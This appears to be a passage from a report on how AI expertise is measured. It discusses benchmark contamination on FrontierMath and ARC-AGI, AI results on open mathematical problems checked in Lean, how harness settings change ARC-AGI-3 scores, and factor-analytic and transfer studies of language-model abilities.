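FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, contains several hundred mathematics problems that take specialists hours to days to solve. Apart from 12 public examples, the problems are private. Each answer is a number or formula, so a program can grade it.

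OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, as Abouzaid and colleagues noted in March 2026, has access to some of the private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI has the full set. The problems OpenAI can see are therefore not strictly held out for its own models. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on them, but outsiders have to trust that it didn't.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the revised version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level. Even if every correct answer was legitimate, a score this high leaves little room to distinguish the model from a better one.

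### Problems that nobody had solved

No human has solved an open problem, so an AI system cannot have seen its solution. Open problems have also become a realistic test. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported results on ten more long-standing problems.

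An examiner still has to make sure a problem is really open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had instead found solutions already in the literature. Searching old papers well is useful, but it is a different ability from proving something new.

Even a real solution to an open problem may owe a lot to earlier work. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that contamination comes in degrees for open problems too. At one extreme, the model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research. Judging where a solution falls requires knowledge of the field and may be hard even for experts.

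OpenAI's largest release, in October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those attempted. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), so people had little opportunity to steer the model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

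Human referees would need a very long time to check hundreds of papers for errors, but OpenAI also released computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core is a small program that checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof that skips its hardest step or relies on an invented theorem fails the check. If a proof passes, the statement written in Lean is true, and readers can know this without trusting the author or following the argument.

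The statement may still differ from the one mathematicians care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote it in Lean and left out "greater than 2", a system could disprove it at once by showing that 2 is not such a sum. Lean would accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain open. A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions carefully, although this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

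The plain-language explanation that accompanies a Lean proof may also contain errors, and readers who want to learn why the result is true depend on it. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), cited in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026), warns in its subtitle that Lean verification does not guarantee a correct natural-language proof. Lean also cannot determine whether a proof is original or copies its main idea from an uncited paper, as Schwartz's proof did.

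A machine-checked proof of an open problem is very strong evidence that a system can do more than repeat stored solutions, because a system that could only do that would have almost no chance of producing one. The proof is much weaker evidence that the system would solve the next problem in the same field.

### Why failed attempts matter

A system's failures show how far a user can rely on it. If two systems each publish ten proofs, but one tried 12 problems and the other tried 4,000, a user should have very different expectations of them. OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried, which made its October results much more informative than a list of successes would have been. Failures do not cast doubt on a correct proof, however. Guessing sometimes gives the right answer on a multiple-choice test, but no realistic number of random guesses would produce a long proof that Lean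 accepts.

Adamczewski and Bloom complain that most announcements give "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark supplies the denominator by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every result. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose 68 interesting and difficult ones from the 652 that were open in August 2026. Each system has $300 per problem to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

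Results are very different when problems are chosen at random. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and gave them to up to three OpenAI models in turn, passing on only those the previous model had not resolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84%, or about 105 of the 125. No experts checked them, so the number of correct results could be lower.

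Many of the accepted answers were also less impressive than "solving an open conjecture" suggests. In the first two rounds, the reviewing model classed about 60% of the counterexamples as ones on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some exploited careless wording. One, for example, was a graph with a single point. Whoever posed the conjecture probably meant to exclude such cases, much as someone might forget to write "greater than 2" in Goldbach's conjecture.

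The success rates in these three collections were about 3%, 9% and 50%. The models and budgets differed, but the choice of problems probably accounts for much of the gap. Some conjectures are open because generations of mathematicians have failed to settle them, and others because hardly anyone has tried. A success rate on "open problems" therefore means little without a record of how much effort people had already put into the problems.

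A failure on a famous open problem is weak evidence against expertise, since human experts have failed too. GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures on the Erdős problems do not place it below mathematicians in general. Its three failures in First Proof count for more, because people had solved those problems. Giving credit for partial progress can make hard problems more informative. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) assesses both complete and incomplete solutions to 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, but has no reference solutions to show whether a promising first step leads anywhere.

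## Learning in unfamiliar environments

A system that proves a new theorem has trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, so its success may reveal little about how it would perform in a field that its training barely covered. Some examiners therefore test how quickly a system can learn a task absent from its training, such as a newly invented game. The best-known tests of this kind come from the AI researcher François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024.

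### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019 Chollet argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it. With enough hand-written rules or training examples, they can make a system good at almost any fixed task, but the system may be helpless when the task changes. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If we leave out the weights he gives to different tasks, his definition is roughly

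intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is harder the more the test situations differ from those the system learned from. Prior knowledge is the relevant knowledge a system has when it starts a task, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Suppose two systems start a new card game with 10 units of prior knowledge each and end up playing equally well, but one needed 10 units of experience and the other needed 990. If the score is skill divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, the first system scores 50 times as high, because the same skill is divided by 20 instead of 1,000.

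*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. Expertise certainly doesn't reduce to efficient learning, since a surgeon who needed twice as many operations as her colleagues to learn a procedure may now perform it just as well. Chollet's measure is closer to general capability, and it is relevant to expertise mainly because experts have to deal with unfamiliar cases.

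### The grid puzzles

Chollet's first test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed area. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the official test puzzles private, so stored answers should not help.

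*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its latest test, recounts the early history of the ARC tests. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with systems that trained further during the test. In March 2025, the foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

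Part of this rise may come from practice. A developer can have a model generate puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden puzzle would probably resemble one the model had practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with both sets, whether or not developers intended it.

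Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stood for which colour. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The model had clearly seen ARC-AGI material in training, but this doesn't establish how much that exposure raised its score, as the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K showed.

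*PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid in ARC-AGI-1 has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. For example, a person who understood a rule for filling enclosed areas could also tell whether someone else had applied it correctly.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player must work out, without any instructions, how to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern in the corner of the screen.

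The designers tried to equalise prior knowledge by using only ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They also avoided similarities with existing video games. To check that two of their own games differed enough, the designers asked whether a single program no more than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. If so, the games were probably too similar.

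Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet. It reserves the last 55 for a competition that never exposes them to outside companies' models. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned from earlier ones.

At a test centre in San Francisco, about 500 members of the public tried out the games, including many that the designers later rejected. They had one attempt at each game and were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

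ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the results as "Humans score 100%". This is true only in the sense that some people can finish any given game. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 people who tried one of the hardest did.

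### Scoring by number of actions

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on how many levels it completes. Thinking costs nothing, but every key press or click counts. If people need *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The human baseline, *h*, is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. If *h* is 20 and the system takes 40 actions (*a*), *h/a* is 0.5, which is below the cap of 1.15. Squaring it gives a score of 25%. With 100 actions, the system would score 4%. A completed level can't score much lower in the official tests, because the foundation stops a run at five times the human baseline.

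Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. If the system completes only the first three levels and matches the human baseline on each, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline on each, its score is about 7%. With the cap of 1.15, a system can make up for a slower level by beating the baseline on another, but it can't score more than 100% for a game. The final score is the average over all the games.

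The number of actions is a fair measure of a system's experience with a particular game, but it covers only part of the denominator in Chollet's definition because it leaves out what the system learned in training. A system that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never played one but learned equally quickly.

Action counts are also not directly comparable between people and models. The human testers were paid for finishing games, not for saving moves, so it made sense for them to explore by pressing a few keys to see what happened. A model can think at length before each move, so some of its advantage in action count may reflect more cautious play.

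### The scores in 2026

At the launch in March, the foundation announced a score of 0.26% for frontier AI, although its paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists 0.50% for the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.18%. A system would score about 0.43% if it completed the first level of five of the 55 semi-private games as efficiently as people and completed no other levels.

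ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing games. The models often noticed what a control did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned a bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Pong and Breakout, and wasted moves on tactics suited to those games. Familiarity can mislead human experts too, as when chess players missed the best move because they saw a familiar one.

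Even a win could be misleading. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while holding a false theory about what clicking did. That level happened to be one that could be passed with the wrong theory. The model stuck to its theory on the next level, where it failed, and never recovered. This is a good reason to give later levels more weight. The same applies to other tests, because an examiner learns more from whether a candidate can build on a success than from the success alone.

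Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.2% in July and finished five public games that no model had finished before. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves.

| Month in 2026 | System | Score on the semi-private games |
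|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the average tester. The designers had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even once the systems could finish the games. But they found that once a leading model had worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

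Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But cost reflects hardware and prices as well as learning, which is why ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead.

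### How the harness changes the verdict

OpenAI had questioned the standard harness before it released GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing mathematical problems and beaten a Pokémon game, so its score of 7.8% looked oddly low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew longer than 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

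OpenAI changed two settings so that one kept the model's reasoning and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games, about ten points more than the model's new score.

The foundation now tests models under both conditions. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the choice matters:

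| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in one harness than with maximum effort in the other. Oddly, in the standard harness, it also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Chance may have played a part, since the foundation runs each test once. A model with its private reasoning switched off may also do more of its thinking in its replies, which the standard harness keeps.

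Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in less than two months.

Which harness is fairer depends on the question. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so preserving a model's reasoning makes its situation more like theirs. Customers can also use the model this way, because the settings are available to anyone. The foundation defends the standard harness, arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should manage by taking its own notes. GPT-6 Astra took much better notes than earlier models. It recorded positions, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, which may be one reason it did so well even with the standard harness.

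A harness can also contain part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one public game, up from 0% without it, but still scored 0% on another. Such a harness partly reflects the intelligence of the people who designed it. Chollet made a similar distinction when he responded to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

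These results make a failure in a single harness much weaker evidence that a system can't learn new games. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a harness wipes their reasoning, 90% of systems that can learn new games fail, and 99% of systems that can't also fail. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.99, or 0.91, and lowers the probability that a system has the ability only from 50% to 48%. If the examiner also tries a harness that preserves reasoning, and only 5% of able systems fail in both, a double failure has a ratio of about 0.05 and lowers the probability from 50% to 5%. The scores below 1% in the spring were single-harness failures of this kind, yet many people took them as evidence that AI systems couldn't learn as people do. The earlier models might have failed in any harness, but nobody could tell that from the official scores.

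ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra alone in First Proof's third batch may be a milder version of the same effect.

### Whether the games were new to the models

Although the semi-private games are secret, their format has been public since the foundation released three preview games in July 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. Every game uses the same kind of grid and controls, and a program can tell whether a player has won. A developer could therefore generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, as the foundation believes developers did with the grid puzzles. In its paper, the foundation calls this a form of overfitting that the official scores should exclude as far as possible, but it can't inspect the companies' training data. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% is consistent with a company having started to train on such games, though there is no direct evidence that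 OpenAI did.

The hidden games could also leak, because the foundation has to send them to the companies' computers to test a model. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, and it compares scores on the public and semi-private games for signs of a leak. This comparison is hard to interpret because the April paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

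The case for treating the hidden games as new problems is that memorising solutions to the public games shouldn't help. The designers gave the hidden games a wider range of rules than the public ones, with little overlap. Skill at particular games carried over poorly in the Duke experiment, and ARC Prize (2026) reports that one competition entrant found results on public games a poor guide to results on hidden ones. GPT-6 Astra also seems to have worked out each game's rules as it went along. When the foundation let it write programs, it started one maze game by writing code to find its way, then added rules for combat when it met guards, and later modelled the guards' patrols.

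People also come to the games with practice. Many of the testers had presumably played video games and knew that keys usually move something and that levels get harder. A model that has learned from thousands of games how to explore a new one has acquired a useful general skill, even if the training was expensive.

Some weaker models scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on the two earlier tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6% on the same three tests. These models may be worse at learning, or their developers may have trained them on grid puzzles but not on games. The harness may also have lowered their scores, and the foundation's list of results doesn't state which one it used for each model.

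The familiar format probably weakens the claim that the models learned from scratch more than the claim that they learned quickly. The rules differ from game to game, so even a well-practised model has to discover them to finish nearly every hidden game in fewer moves than most successful players. It is unclear how the same model would do if the format changed too. Examiners could test this by giving it games with different controls and a different kind of display, much as Wu and colleagues compared common number bases with rare ones.

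### What the games leave out

When the best scores were still below 1%, Chollet said that a rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within months. The foundation had said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI. It called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI, and Knoop wrote that the evidence for that was lacking.

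This position is consistent, because failing at something people can do may count against general intelligence even if succeeding doesn't establish it. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In most professional work, a practitioner also has to decide what is worth achieving, and may wait months to see the result of a decision. Even a good result doesn't prove the decision was right, because a patient, for example, may recover despite the wrong treatment.

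The games are also short. People who finished one took a median of about eight minutes. A high score is therefore evidence that a system can quickly learn tasks of about that length, but much weaker evidence that it could master a field that takes people years to learn.

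## Transfer from one field to another

People who see an AI system prove theorems or master new games often expect it to be good at law or medicine too. They may be relying on any of three claims. The first is that the system does well in many fields. The second is that scores in different fields are correlated, so a model that outscores others in mathematics usually outscores them in law as well. The third is that learning mathematics makes a system better at law, which is transfer in the strict sense.

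Broad training can make the first two claims true without any transfer. Suppose three models store medical and legal facts separately. The small model has 20% of the facts in each field, the medium one 50% and the large one 80%. Medical and legal scores would be perfectly correlated across the three models, but if the developer taught the small model every remaining legal fact, its medical score would stay at 20%.

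To detect transfer, a researcher could train one copy of a model on law and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare their scores in medicine. The dart-throwing experiment had a similar design, since only one group of children heard about refraction. Training language models for such experiments is expensive, so most evidence comes from the scores of finished models.

### How factor analysis works

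In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, caused this pattern. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in an exact straight-line relation, and 0 means that they have no such relation.

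Suppose a large group of models takes four tests, with these invented correlations:

| | Mathematics | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Medicine | | | 0.42 |

A single factor can reproduce all six numbers. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. Here the loadings are 0.9 for programming, 0.8 for mathematics, 0.7 for medicine and 0.6 for law. If the tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. For programming and mathematics, that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, so on average the factor accounts for

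(0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36)/4 = 0.575,

or about 58%.

One factor does not always fit, because four loadings have to produce six correlations. If programming and mathematics correlated at 0.85 and the other numbers stayed the same, no set of loadings would reproduce all six. The analyst would have to add a second factor for whatever programming and mathematics share with each other but not with medicine and law.

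Because the method uses only the scores, it can't distinguish models that use one reasoning ability across fields from models that have a separate store of facts for each field, as long as those stores grow together.

### A general factor across language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied factor analysis to language models' scores on 12 tests, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, history, health, ethics and everyday reasoning. The scores came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-copies and models no longer on the site.

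The models' scores on different tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

The factor may look stronger than it is because the tests were alike. Nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of subjects, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this, but point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60. They add that the models' tests were very reliable, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired.

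The narrower abilities beneath the general one are less certain. Ilić and Gignac expected four, including reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but that model produced impossible values. They then explored the same data and settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The correlation between two tests also appears to be a poor guide to how similar their subjects are, since the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test.

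Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning how much the models have learned. The factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects model size. When Kearns included size in a statistical model of leaderboard results, the dominant factor disappeared.

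Like size, time can make two things correlate when neither causes the other. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. A study that compares models released years apart will likewise find high correlations, because, as Epoch AI notes, such models differ on almost any task. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reduced this problem by analysing each period separately. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the leading component, which is closely related to the general factor, accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among models from September 2024 onwards, it accounted for only 64%. The later period contains just four models with complete results, far too few to tell whether the drop means that models have begun to specialise.

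### Differences between models and abilities inside them

Even if a factor could be defended against all these objections, it would describe how models differ from each other, which need not correspond to anything inside a single model. No car could race without wheels, but wheels explain none of the differences in speed among racing cars because all the cars have them. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who favour a different method, make the same point about language models. If every model in a study can read English fluently, reading ability can't explain why some score higher than others, so factor analysis won't detect it. It also won't detect an ability that all the models lack.

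The number of factors depends on which models and tests a study includes. According to the ADeLe Team, different analyses of language models have found one, two or three factors. The factors found in people are more stable because people's abilities change little from one decade to the next, whereas developers replace their models every few months.

A general factor still helps with prediction, so someone who knows only a model's score in mathematics can guess its rank in law better than chance. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so a model's rank on one benchmark typically accounts for a bit less than half of the variation in its rank on a benchmark from another category. The share would probably be smaller among models released at about the same time, which are usually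 the ones a buyer has to choose between.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses these correlations to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so averaging their scores would reward those that took easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. They assume that a model with capability *C* scores

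1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*. The number α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If *C* equals *D*, the score is 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below scores 27%.

The formula can compare two models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark whose difficulty is set at 0, which gives X a capability of 1. Model Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2, and 27% on a hard one. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore 3. If model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, its capability is also 3, two units above X's. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairings.

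Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks into an index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. Later in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

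A single number can give the wrong answer for a particular field. In an earlier comparison, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported these scores:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led overall partly because of its mathematics score of 170, which was a record. Someone choosing a programming assistant by overall score would have picked the model with the lower software score. However, the gaps are small, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for an earlier model, o1, was almost three points wide.

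Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern in 2025. The most important dimension after general capability was "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, which were then strong at programming but weak at mathematics and vision. Developers had apparently concentrated on different skills.

The ADeLe Team object that the scale depends on which other models and benchmarks the calculation includes. Epoch AI says that a model's score can change slightly without being retested, because new results from other models enter the same calculation. This may be why GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's comparison and 169 in November. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

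### Ability profiles

An alternative is to decide in advance which abilities matter and rate every question by how much of each it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 scales. Most are for abilities such as logical reasoning, or for knowledge of broad subjects. One is for how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

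Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. In their simplified example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Total scores would not be enough to predict this failure, since the model's abilities add up to 9 and the question's demands to only 5.

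Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly, using the ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, as would using the model's average score for every question. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones (0.79).

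Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. This is a different measure, and it is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 study, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time.

The profiles suggest that different abilities have different sources. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason at length before they answer mainly improved logical and mathematical reasoning and, more surprisingly, answers to questions about what other people think. Even some small models gained from this training but remained weak on knowledge. A single general factor would hide this difference, which matters when judging whether a model that reasons well also knows the law.

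The profiles suggest another reason why scores in different fields correlate. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on most of the other abilities. If a law exam and a medical exam both require careful reading, a model that reads better will do better on both, even if it has learned no more law or medicine.

The most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the best models did not consistently fail even the hardest ones, so using the method on the leading models of late 2026 would require much harder questions. The predictions were also least dependable where they would be most useful, because they worsened most on unfamiliar benchmarks for models trained to reason.

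### Training on mathematics alone

Profiles and factors describe finished models, so they can't show whether learning in one field caused an improvement in another. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) examines how mathematical training affects other abilities. The researchers took more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics and tested them on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

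The Transferability Index divides a model's improvement in another field by its improvement in mathematics. If training raised a model's mathematics scores by 40% and its science scores by 10%, the index for science would be 25%. If its science scores fell, the index would be negative. Gains in mathematics transferred to other fields in some models but not in others.

These models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the supervised version often lost some of its general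 abilities.

Huan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity and choice of words before and after training, and found that supervised training changed both much more than reinforcement learning did. A plausible explanation is that imitating someone else's solutions forces a model to change how it writes about everything, while reinforcement learning mostly makes it more likely to use good methods it already had.

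This experiment is much better evidence of transfer than a correlation, because the versions started out identical and trained only on mathematics. It also shows that improving in one field can make a model worse in others, even though Ilić and Gignac found only positive correlations. But the supervised version learned from solutions it had not written, while the other learned from its own, so the source of the text may matter as much as the training method. The model was also fairly small, and larger ones may lose less ability in other fields.

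It is also unclear what transferred in the successful version. Qwen3-14B's earlier training had already covered science and programming. The mathematical training may have taught it habits, such as checking each step or trying a second approach, that helped it use that earlier material. This would still be transfer, and human experts benefit from such habits too. But such habits can't supply missing facts, such as the contents of a statute, so the gains should be largest in fields where the model's training covered the facts but its reasoning is poor.

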